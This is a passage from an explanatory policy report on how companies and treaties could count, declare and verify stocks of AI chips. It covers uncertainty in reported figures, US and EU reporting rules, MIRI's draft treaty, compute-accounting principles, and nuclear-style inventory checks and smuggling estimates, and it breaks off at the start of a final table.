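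- **Chips in transit.** Staff may not record a delivery until days after it arrives, and a supplier may record it earlier. The company should state how many chips its suppliers had sent that it had not yet received.
- **Conversion factors.** The company knows which models it has, but some chips lack a clear published speed. It should give the factor it used for each model, so that readers can replace it.
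- **Rented capacity.** If the supplier doesn't provide the number and models of the chips, the company has to estimate them and should give an interval.

The interval should apply only to the uncertain part of the total. Suppose a company has counted 600,000 H100e of its own and estimates that it rents another 400,000, give or take 10%. Its total is 1 million, with a range of 960,000 to 1.04 million. Publishing only "1 million, plus or minus 4%" would hide that the company is sure of 600,000 of them.

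### Rounding, bands and intervals

A company that doesn't want to publish an exact number, or doesn't have one, can round it, place it in a band or give an interval. Here is how a company with about 1.23 million H100e might do each:

| Form | Example | What it tells readers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 1.2 million | the figure is between 1.15 and 1.25 million | can distort the growth of a small fleet |
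| Band | 1–2 million | the figure is somewhere in the band | hides growth within the band |
| 90% interval | 1.1–1.4 million | the true value is probably in this range | depends on the estimator's judgement |

Rounding is the simplest way to state uncertainty, and it adds little error if the steps are small compared with the total. OpenAI's power figures are apparently rounded to the nearest 0.1 GW, which is a large step compared with its 2024 totals. The reported rise from 0.2 to 0.6 GW that year could be growth by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 (0.25 to 0.55 GW) to 4.3 (0.15 to 0.65 GW), rather than exactly 3. Rounding to two significant figures would keep the rounding error within 5% for a fleet of any size.

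Rounding should also be the last step in a calculation. Epoch AI leaves many of its quarterly estimates unrounded because sums of unrounded numbers are slightly more accurate, and it warns readers not to mistake the extra digits for precision.

Reporting capacity in bands is useful when the exact number is a trade secret. A regulator that only needs to know whether a company has more than 1 million H100e can use a band that starts there. But a company that grows from 1.1 to 1.9 million stays in the 1–2 million band, while one that grows from 1.9 to 2.1 million moves up a band and appears to have grown more. Totals are also imprecise, since five companies in the 1–2 million band could have anywhere from 5 to 10 million H100e combined. The regulator should set the band limits in advance, because a company that chose its own could report 1.05 million as "1 to 3 million" to impress investors.

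A band and an interval can look identical in print, so the range needs a label. If "1 to 2 million" is a band, the company's figure is definitely in that range, whereas a 90% interval leaves a one-in-ten chance that the true value is outside it. A company can use both. For example, it might publish a band for the chips it has counted and an interval for those it rents.

A public declaration works best when the company rounds the number of chips it has counted to two or three significant figures and gives a 90% interval for anything it has estimated. Companies that would otherwise publish nothing can fall back on bands, and a regulator can still ask them for the exact count in private.

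Many published figures have no uncertainty interval. Epoch AI warns that a missing interval means it has no probabilistic model for the figure, not that it is completely confident. For example, Tesla reported 120,000 H100-equivalents of training capacity at the end of September 2025 without explaining how it converted its capacity to that unit, and Epoch AI takes the number at face value.

Extra digits can give the same false impression. Epoch's estimate that Cambricon sold 110,232 Siyuan 590s in 2025 assumes the price of the company's small edge chips did not change from 2024. If that price had halved, Cambricon would have sold twice as many edge chips for the same revenue, leaving about 103,000 Siyuan 590s, 7% fewer. Writing "about 110,000, no interval estimated" would give readers a better idea of how much to rely on the estimate.

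## What do laws and treaty proposals ask holders to declare?

Neither US nor EU law seems to require AI developers to declare all the AI chips they hold. US export rules limit the chips that companies send abroad, and an EU energy law requires data centres to report their electric power. The US Commerce Department came closest in 2024, when it proposed a reporting rule for large computing clusters, but it never finalized the rule. Two treaty proposals from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would go much further.

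| Text | Unit and threshold | Who reports? | Stored, idle and spare chips | Rented chips | How often, and who sees it? | Legal state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reporting rule (2024) | operations per second, above 10²⁰ in one linked cluster | US companies and residents | undefined | undefined | quarterly, confidential | never final |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | TPP exported, with limits per country and company | exporters, and owners that want their own limit | count from export | count for the owner | with each licence; country totals public | not enforced, but still on the books in May |
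| US rule on exports to China (January 2026) | TPP of one chip model, up to 50% of US shipments | exporters | count from shipment | names of some remote users | with each application, to the government | in force |
| EU data-centre reporting | kilowatts of installed IT equipment, from 500 | data-centre owners and operators | count if installed | count at the site | yearly; public sees totals | in force |
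| Treaty proposal: chip register (2024) | number of chips, no fixed minimum | operators, checked by inspectors | stay on the register | count at the site | first inventory, then continuous tracking | proposal |
| Treaty proposal: MIRI draft agreement (2025) | H100e, above 16 in one place | holders, under national reporting duties | count wherever they are | count wherever they are | continuous monitoring | proposal |

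### A US rule for large clusters

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that US companies report large computing clusters every quarter. It defined a cluster as a set of machines linked by networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second "for AI training, without sparsity". The machines could be in different buildings.

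This definition settles two of the usual questions about peak speed, because it excludes sparse ratings and counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. But it doesn't fix the precision, so the number of chips that would trigger a report could vary by a factor of two or more:

| Precision | H100s | GB200 packages |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit | about 101,000 | 40,000 |
| Dense 8-bit | about 51,000 | 20,000 |
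| Dense 4-bit | no 4-bit mode | 10,000 |

A company with 60,000 H100s in one cluster would have to report if its computing capacity were counted at 8-bit precision. If it trained its models at 16 bits, it could argue that it was well below the threshold.

The rule also applies to each cluster separately, not to the company's total. Even at 8-bit precision, a company with 120,000 H100s split equally among three clusters, with only slow links between them, would not have to report any, while a rival with 51,000 in one cluster would.

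A company would have to report when it acquired, developed or came into possession of a cluster, or planned to do so within six months. If it had nothing new to report, it would confirm this for seven quarters and could then stop. The proposed regulation has no separate entry for chips that leave, although the Bureau's introduction mentions "additions, updates, or changes". Anyone who wanted to know the year-end stock would have to reconstruct it from these notices.

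Executive Order 14110, on which the proposal was based, called for reporting each cluster's location and total computing power. But the four topics that the proposed regulation requires the Bureau's follow-up questions to cover all concern models: training plans, ownership of the trained model, safety tests, and other safety information. The Bureau could also have asked about computing power, and presumably would have, but the regulation does not specify how to calculate it.

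"Possession" is also undefined. When Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX still owned and ran the site. Either company could claim that the other possessed the cluster, or both could report it. Idle chips would seem to count if they were connected, because a theoretical maximum doesn't depend on whether the chips are in use. Spares in a storeroom would seem not to count, because they have no network connection. It is unclear whether chips already in racks but waiting for power would count.

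President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule. The Bureau's authority to survey companies comes from an older law, the Defense Production Act, and the Bureau had already sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. A later administration could therefore probably revive the reporting without new legislation.

### Limits on chips sent abroad

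The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip exports to about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* calls each country's limit an "installed base" allocation, measured in TPP, but the Bureau planned to count only exports and reexports made from 1 January 2025 onward. A country that already had 100,000 H100s would therefore start at zero, and a newly exported chip would use up part of the limit even if it was never installed. The Bureau's page mentions no credit for chips that fail, so an imported replacement would apparently count in addition to the chip it replaced.

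Companies that met the security requirements could get limits of their own, and chips imported under those limits would not count toward the host country's limit. The Bureau gives the example of a company that first imports chips under an ordinary licence and later qualifies for its own limit. Only the chips it imported before qualifying count toward the country's limit, even if all its chips are in the same building. The public total for a country could therefore be far below the number of chips there.

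One kind of company limit covered the equivalent of up to 320,000 "advanced GPUs" over two years, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is about 5.1 billion TPP if "advanced GPUs" means H100s, or 12.8 billion if it means GB200 packages.

Companies from close allies could get a different limit, which let them place up to 7% of their global AI computing capacity in other countries. How much capacity that allows depends on which chips are counted. For Google at the end of 2025, it was about 349,000 H100e counting every chip it owned, but about 239,000 counting only the chips that Epoch AI estimates were running.

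The rule is clearer about rented chips. The owner should apply, and if it can't certify everything itself, it must name the other companies involved. Its application alone would not show how much each customer uses.

In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. A year later, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. People often describe the rule as withdrawn, and a law firm's advisory on Mondaq calls its restrictions revoked, but these descriptions are accurate only in practice. The department also drafted a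 rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The rule in operation is the January 2026 rule on exports to China. To apply its 50% cap, the Bureau of Industry and Security compares exports of a chip model with all US shipments of that model, from the first delivery to the date of the licence application. IFP estimates that this could allow exports of between 787,000 and 1 million H200s, which implies that US customers had received about 1.6 to 2 million. Applicants must give the Bureau the number of units, so it doesn't have to estimate.

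The US total is cumulative, so it never falls, and China's limit would stay the same even if American companies scrapped half their H200s. The limit also rises very little once a chip model stops selling. Even if all 23,000 Hopper chips that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025 had been H200s for American customers, they would have raised the limit by 11,500.

For rented chips, exporters must list the intended cloud customers that are in, or have their headquarters or parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. They don't have to state how many chips each customer can use. The rule also doesn't specify whether an applicant must count other exporters' shipments toward the limit of 50% of US shipments. If two exporters each counted only their own, both could stay within the limit while their combined total exceeded it.

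Two bills in Congress would add to these controls. The Chip Security Act would make the Bureau require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would write export controls on advanced chips into law. According to Mondaq, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed both in 2026, and the Senate's annual defence bill included companion versions. Neither had become law as of that autumn. Location tracking could help confirm where exported chips are, but it would not produce a total for an American developer whose chips never leave the country.

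### Installed power in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 European Commission regulation require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year. By Epoch AI's wattage figures, that threshold corresponds to about 344 H100s, or four full racks of GB200s. It covers all IT equipment, so many sites without AI chips have to report too.

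Installed IT power is useful because it avoids the confusion between IT and facility power. Operators also report server capacity, but that comes from a benchmark for ordinary processors and probably reveals little about AI chips. Neither figure gives the number of chips or their models.

Each report covers a site, so a chip counts toward the site where it is installed, regardless of who rents it. Installed chips add to the site's installed power even when idle, but boxed chips and spares don't. The public database shows totals for countries, not for individual data centres or the developers that rent capacity in them. These choices make sense for a law about energy use, but a regulator who wanted to compare developers would have to ask each operator for its chip models and the share of capacity that each customer rents.

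### Registers for a treaty

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart propose that states first locate all AI chips through operators' reports and physical inspections. Monitors would then track the chips so that none could leave a declared site unnoticed. Newer chips might instead report their own locations.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because chips come from a narrow supply chain and a hidden building may be hard to find. Several small data centres can also train one model together, so the size of a single site may not reveal much. They suggest leaving out some sites with few AI chips but set no fixed minimum, and they warn that even groups of about 5,000 chips could take part in a large training run.

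A register like this has to include stored and spare chips, since an operator could otherwise remove a chip from the count by unplugging it. Idle chips create another problem, because operators would also keep a record of the work their chips had done. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s declares them idle for 10% of a 30-day month:

- Idle time: 10,000 × 720 hours × 10% = 720,000 chip-hours
- Operations possible in that time, at 40% of the 8-bit peak: about 2 × 10²⁴

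That is twice the largest training run that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. An entry of "idle" would therefore need as much evidence as any other (see "How could a declared total be checked?"). For a rented chip, the data-centre operator knows where it is, but often only the customer knows what it computes, so both would have to supply information for the record.

The draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be led by the United States and China. It has two thresholds for training and one for hardware:

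- Parties may not carry out training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- More than 16 H100e of chips in one place must be in a monitored facility.

The speed of 16 H100s helps explain the hardware limit. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, they would reach 10²² operations in about nine days and 10²⁴ in two and a half years. A single unmonitored group of chips could therefore do a small unapproved run quite easily, but a forbidden run would take years. Ten groups that managed to train together efficiently could finish a forbidden run in three months, so inspectors would also have to look for links between groups that are each within the limit.

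The limit applies to a place, so the chips' status and ownership matter less than in the other texts. A storeroom with 17 H100s would be over the limit even if nobody had ever switched them on, whether the company owned or rented them.

The choice of conversion formula still matters near the limit. For a chip with a 16-bit speed of 320 trillion operations per second and no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's formula would allow 98 chips outside monitored facilities, while one based on TPP would allow 49.

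Governments would find existing chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence work, power monitoring and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory onward. The notes to the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest monitoring the production of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory inside an AI chip's package) and computing dies, and every step from packaging to server assembly. This would cover partly built and unsold chips, which most public totals leave out.

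The notes also suggest that inspectors could recognise an AI chip by features such as a large amount of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. This test would exclude most gaming cards, which use a cheaper kind of memory. The notes describe the test as a snapshot of current chips, and it would need regular revision because designers could build AI chips that rely on other memory.

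Under the draft treaty, non-member countries could not buy chips from members but could rent them remotely, because the rented chips would remain under monitoring. No government has adopted the draft, which acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

### Seven principles for counting compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting the cost and compute of developing a model. The principles are meant to close loopholes without discouraging safety work. They cover resources used over a period, and their definition of development excludes buying hardware, so some work better than others for counting the chips or capacity someone holds at a given time.

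| Principle for developing a model | For a stock of chips |
|---|---|
| 1. Count all the cost and compute the project uses | yes: count every chip, including idle ones |
| 2. Exclude open resources that others provide for free | no |
| 3. Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | no |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | for rented capacity |
| 5. Require itemised reports that auditors can check | yes |
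| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | in part: use two technical measures |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | yes, but recalculate earlier totals |

The first principle is a response to selective counting. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. Casper and colleagues object that this left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that DeepSeek used to help train V3. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out discarded experiments and repeated calculations. A company could similarly mislead people about its chip stock by declaring only the cluster that trained its best-known model. Including idle chips goes further than the original principle, because an idle chip has used no compute.

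The second principle exempts free models and datasets because their true cost is hard to trace and anyone can use them. Neither reason applies to chips. If a cloud company lends a developer 10,000 chips for free, nobody else can use them while they are on loan. They should count as the developer's rented capacity.

Casper and colleagues see a loophole here, because a developer could release half of its work as an open model and then leave that half out of the count. They suggest still counting what the same developer released in, for example, the previous six months. A regulator could take a similar precaution with chips by asking which ones a company moved to an affiliate shortly before the reporting date.

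The exemption for safety work would be a mistake in a stock count. Chips that test a model for dangerous abilities can also train a new model, so a company near a limit could label a cluster "safety" and later change its use. A government that wants to encourage safety research can raise the company's limit or approve the extra chips separately, while still including them in the total.

Estimates are reasonable when a customer buys computing time and can't see the hardware, but less so for chips in the company's own building, which its staff can count. The itemised report is probably the most useful of the seven principles for a stock of chips. It would list chip models, statuses and rentals, with the reasons for each estimate, so a regulator could correct one entry without discarding the total.

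Casper and colleagues want training rules to apply when either cost or compute is high, because developers can trade one for the other. For a stock of chips, arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth are better measures than cost, which depends heavily on when and where the company bought or rented the chips. The January 2026 export rule already sets separate limits for speed and bandwidth.

Updating standards is also harder for a stock than for a single training run, because people compare stocks over time. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing standards every three or six months. A regulator could review the list of chip models that often, but should change the unit much less often.

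### The case against disclosure

A company has good reasons not to publish details of its chips, because a rival could use that information to learn about its costs and suppliers and guess when its next model will be ready. The information requested in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal would have been especially revealing because it included plans up to six months ahead. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

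Confidential filing protects companies fairly well from competitors, although a leak is still possible. Under the Defense Production Act, the Bureau may not publish business information from its surveys unless the President decides that withholding it would harm national defence. The public therefore learns nothing unless the government or the company publishes a less detailed figure.

Delaying publication would let the public see more. If a company's capacity quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025, a six-month-old figure is half its current capacity and a year-old figure is a quarter. That gives the company considerable protection, while researchers still get an accurate record of past growth. The delay has to be the same for every company, or those with longer delays will look smaller.

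Governments can also publish combined totals, as the EU does. If a total covers only two companies, though, each can subtract its own chips and learn the other's number. With five companies of similar size, each learns only the sum for the other four, but readers cannot compare developers, which may be why they wanted the figures.

Declaring addresses raises a separate security concern. A list of sites could help thieves, spies or saboteurs, and a government database of every cluster would be an attractive target. But readers can compare totals without addresses, so a company can publish one number for all its sites and give the locations only to inspectors. Keeping locations secret does little to protect the largest data centres, since Epoch AI has already located many of them. Secrecy is more useful for small sites and for warehouses of boxed chips, which may be easier to steal than chips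 in a running rack.

Reporting seems to cost a large developer little. The Bureau estimated that its 2024 proposal would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, and it expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, which is about 333 hours each if there are 15. At an assumed $100 an hour, each company would spend about $33,000 a year, slightly more than the price of one H100. The Bureau may have underestimated the hours, but even ten times that cost would be trivial for a company with 50,000 H100s.

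For a university with 20 H100s, $33,000 a year would be a real burden. A high threshold would spare such small holders, but the texts set very different ones. The 2024 proposal starts at about 51,000 H100s, measured at 8-bit speed, while the MIRI draft starts just above 16. The lower threshold would cover many small holders, so the declaration form would need to be much simpler.

The hardest objection is that the number of chips is only weakly related to risk. A company may use some of its chips to recommend videos, and a developer with better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B as near the frontier in 2025 and puts its training compute at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, 500 H100s could perform that many operations in just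 under five months. Such a cluster is about 1% of the size that would have triggered a report under the 2024 proposal.

This is a good argument against treating a chip count as a measure of danger or relying on a high threshold alone, but it is less persuasive against counting itself. A total still gives an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done with its declared chips, which a treaty inspector needs to know. It can also help a regulator decide which companies to question about their AI models. To cover smaller clusters without overburdening their owners, a regulator could ask small holders for a single line once a year, giving the number of each chip model they hold, and require the full breakdown by status and rental only from large holders.

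## How could a declared total be checked?

Inspectors could check a declared number of chips much as they check a country's declared uranium, by comparing the records with what is on site. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world, starts from states' own declarations and checks them using a method called material balance. This method would work well for chips that are in the records, but it couldn't find chips that were never recorded.

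### One year's balance

The operator starts with the stock at the last count, adds what arrived and subtracts what left. This gives the book inventory, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes as the amount that should be on site. A glossary from the US Department of Energy, based on IAEA documents, calls the difference between the book inventory and the physical count "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

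MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical stock at the beginning, X is everything that arrived, Y is everything that left, and PE is the physical stock at the end. Here is a year's balance for a company with AI chips:

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 1,000,000 |
| Received | +400,000 |
| Transferred to other holders | −50,000 |
| Retired and destroyed | −30,000 |
| Expected at the end | 1,320,000 |
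| Found | 1,305,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 15,000 |

The gap is 1.1% of the expected stock, and it has several possible explanations:

- **Deliveries in transit.** The company received about 7,700 chips a week. If it records a delivery when the supplier sends it, two weeks of deliveries on the road would explain the whole gap.
- **Different units.** The books may count GPU packages, while the inspectors counted 15,000 superchips, with two packages each, as one chip each.
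- **Repairs.** At an annual failure rate of 9%, about 104,000 chips would fail in a year. Suppose one in seven went back to the maker, and the company recorded the replacement as an arrival but forgot the return. That also comes to about 15,000.
- **An old mistake.** The opening count may have been 15,000 too high.
- **Diversion.** Someone may have stolen the chips, sold them secretly or moved them to a hidden site.

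Much larger gaps can come from honest mistakes, at least in estimates. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category called "Other". The error had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%.

The inspectors can test most of these explanations quickly. Chips in transit will have arrived a month later, and opening one rack is enough to show whether superchips were miscounted. To test the other explanations, the inspectors need a list of serial numbers. Each missing chip should have a delivery note, a repair ticket or a sales invoice that shows where it went. The list also helps inspectors find errors that partly cancel out, since a gap of 15,000 could come from 40,000 missing chips and 25,000 unlisted ones.

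### How large a gap is suspicious?

With bulk material such as uranium powder, inspectors expect a gap, because no scale is perfect and some material stays behind in the equipment. They judge the gap against the combined measurement error. Suppose a plant handled the same quantities as in the table, but in kilograms, and measured each with an independent standard error of 0.5%. The standard error of the balance would be:

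√(5,000² + 2,000² + 250² + 150² + 6,525²) ≈ 8,500 kg

A gap of 15,000 kg is less than twice that. Measurement errors alone would cause a gap at least as large, in either direction, about one year in thirteen.

The Department of Energy's glossary says that, for things people can count, the gap between the recorded and counted totals should be zero, and any other result needs investigation. Chips can be counted, so no particular number of missing chips separates a mistake from concealment. The company should be able to explain even one missing chip, and it may have an innocent explanation for 15,000.

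How hard inspectors should pursue a gap depends on what the missing chips could do. If all 15,000 were H100s running at 40% of their 8-bit peak, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 23 hours. A treaty inspector couldn't ignore that gap, but someone comparing two developers could, because the expected and actual stock both round to 1.3 million.

A gap is more suspicious if it remains after a second count, if the company has no records for the missing serial numbers, or if it recurs every year in the same direction. A timing error usually reverses in the next period, but a company that diverts 15,000 chips a year will have diverted 75,000 after five years. One reasonable rule would give the company a month to trace the missing chips. Inspectors would then assume that any still missing are in use somewhere and include them when calculating what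 the company could have trained.

### From uranium to chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how states could apply this kind of accounting to chips. Each advanced AI chip would have a unique identifier, and states would report its specifications and location to an international organisation. Chips for data centres could only be in a factory, a data centre, a declared store, a facility that destroys chips, or on the way between them for a limited time. Inspectors would then check every way a chip could leave the accounts:

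| How a chip could disappear | How inspectors could notice |
|---|---|
| A factory makes more than it reports | instruments on the machines, records of materials bought, checks on what leaves the gate |
| Someone removes it from a data centre or store | random checks of listed chips, cameras |
| Someone diverts it in transit | cameras on the journey, checks at the destination |
| The holder claims to have destroyed it | inspectors present at the destruction |

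The last check matters in the worked year because the books would have matched the count exactly if the company had reported 45,000 retired chips instead of 30,000. Inspectors therefore need evidence for chips that have left the stock as much as for chips still in it.

Baker also explains why a detailed declaration is harder to fake. If Russia declared only a total number of missiles, another country would have to know about many bases to disprove it. If Russia declared a number for each base, a visit to one base could be enough. A chip declaration to an inspectorate should therefore give the number at each site.

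The comparison with nuclear safeguards is encouraging in two respects. Chips can have serial numbers, which inspectors already use to track missiles and nuclear fuel assemblies. Chips also come from very few factories, while uranium comes from many more places. According to *Article VI* (If Anyone Builds It), notes to MIRI's draft treaty, TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine essential to producing them.

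Chips are harder to check in other respects. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but a chip leaves no such trace. For years, American and Soviet monitors living beside missile factories in each other's countries examined only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. Because chips are small, monitors at a chip factory would have to look inside much smaller boxes.

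Chips also lose their importance faster than plutonium. Baker suggests that holders could keep old chips in monitored storage until they are obsolete, so inspectors wouldn't have to watch them being destroyed. But chips become obsolete because companies keep making better ones. If a treaty restricted new chips, old ones would stay valuable for longer, including any that had gone missing.

### How many chips to inspect

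Inspectors can check a sample instead of all 1,320,000 chips. Baker, following an earlier proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, suggests that they choose serial numbers at random from a site's list and ask the operator to show them those chips.

Suppose the company has 20 sites with 66,000 listed chips each, and the 15,000 missing chips are spread evenly, so that each site lacks 750, or 1.14% of its list. If inspectors check *n* chips at one site, their chance of finding at least one missing is:

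chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

With 100 chips, the chance is 68%. The table gives the sample needed for higher chances:

| Share of listed chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1.14% | 263 | 403 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,600 |

The required sample size depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the list. If an inspector needs ten minutes to find a chip and read its number, checking 263 chips takes about 44 hours, or one long day for a team of five.

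The company could defeat this plan by listing all 15,000 missing chips at a single site. Nearly a quarter of that site's list would be false, so 12 checks there would probably reveal it, but inspectors who picked one of the 20 sites at random would have only a 5% chance of choosing that one. They can avoid this problem by drawing 263 chips at random from the whole company's list and checking each where it is supposed to be, an average of 13 per site. They have to visit the sites at about the same time, or the company could move chips from one to the next. Baker's proposal that chips stay at each site for a minimum time would help, because an operator couldn't claim to have just shipped out the chip an inspector asked for.

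A single missing chip proves little, since it may be in a repair shop, but inspectors should ask for the paperwork and take a larger sample.

Sampling from the list also can't reveal chips that are missing from it. To find those, inspectors have to start from the machines, choosing racks at random, reading the chips' numbers and looking for them in the records. If 1.14% of the chips in the building were unlisted, 263 checks would again give a 95% chance of finding one. Baker would also have inspectors search rooms that supposedly contain no chips, and would post guards at the exits so that nobody could carry chips out during the visit.

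Both samples depend on serial numbers being hard to copy. In written testimony to the US House science committee, Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment before an inspection. Inspectors should therefore read an identifier from the chip itself rather than from a label on the server.

### Evidence from outside the company

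**Production and sales records.** The makers' records are probably the best check on arrivals, because each chip a company receives should also appear as a shipment in its supplier's books. Nuclear accountants call a mismatch between the two a "shipper/receiver difference", a term with its own entry in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*. Inspectors could check the makers' records against the wafers, packaging and memory that each maker uses, which Epoch AI already estimates from outside.

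**Chip registries.** A registry would link these records by listing every chip's current holder and location. In the worked year, the 50,000 chips the company transferred should appear as arrivals in other holders' accounts, so the company would need an accomplice to report a false transfer. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, included draft text for an AI chip notification requirement in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025).

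**Customs data** offer one check, because two countries' records of the same trade should roughly agree. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries sometimes attribute goods differently when the goods travel through a third country. Customs categories are also much broader than AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) has to use a code for processors and controllers in general, which covered $304 billion of imports in 2023. Customs declarations may also be false. The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026) reports that officers found AI chips in 72 servers declared as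 ordinary computer parts.

**Power use.** A power meter can expose a large exaggeration. If a site claims to run 66,000 GB200s at full load, its IT equipment should draw about 138 megawatts, and a reading of 70 megawatts would need an explanation. But 750 extra GB200s would add only about 1.6 megawatts, which ordinary changes in workload could hide, and chips in storage draw no power. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often such a test would give false alarms.

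Infrared satellite images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre, but they can't detect boxed chips in a warehouse or identify the chip models in a known building. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

**Location checks.** A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem nearer. The main weakness, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. Anyone who extracted the key could have another machine answer from the declared site while the chip was elsewhere.

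### Chips that never entered the books

Suppose the company in the worked example had received 415,000 chips during the year, recorded 400,000 and sent the other 15,000 straight to a hidden building. Its balance would show no sign of them that year or later. The IAEA's earlier system had a similar weakness. Baker recounts that it concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although the weapons programmes behind them all ended or came to light before they produced a weapon.

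Smuggled chips are the clearest case for AI. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates:

| | Diversion | Resale |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | indictments and press reports of diverted or missing chips, almost 300,000 H100e | number of sellers in China and chips sold by each |
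| Main adjustment | chips that nobody detected, and allegations that may be false | chips that buyers imported without a reseller |
| Central estimate | 530,000 H100e | 700,000 H100e |
| 90% interval | 180,000–1.6 million | 230,000–2.3 million |

The diversion estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggled chips that is detected. Epoch's central guess is about a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. At a detection rate of 10%, each detected chip implies ten smuggled chips, while at 80% it implies 1.25. The resale estimate is no more precise, because it is based on an assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year.

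Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion estimate. The lower end of the combined estimate, 290,000, is higher than the lower end of either one. This lower end is probably too high, because some cases appear in both estimates, so their errors are not fully independent.

The second-largest case resembles a failed material balance. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has shown in court that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and the low end of Epoch's range for this case is zero.

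Direct records show far less. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 each, that is fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume because it counted only chips named in the documents. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but it called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

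These figures matter most for the first declaration under a treaty, because every later total is calculated from it. Epoch's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own production. If China declared only those, it would omit about 35% of its real stock on the central estimate, and 19% to 57% across the interval. The omission might not be deliberate, because the omitted chips passed through many small sellers and the government may not know who has them.

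Inspectors couldn't use Epoch's estimate to correct the declaration, because its uncertainty interval is about as wide as the whole fleet in the worked example. They would need the holders of smuggled chips to report them. Selling these chips isn't illegal within China, according to Epoch, so holders have less to fear from their own government than from American export authorities. A treaty could encourage reporting by letting holders register any chip without penalty for a set period, however they had obtained it. The United States might dislike forgiving the smuggling, but without this amnesty the accounts could start with hundreds of thousands of chips missing.

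### What is possible now?

The methods needed to count chips are much closer to ready than the methods needed to check what the chips compute:

| Method | How soon? | Source |
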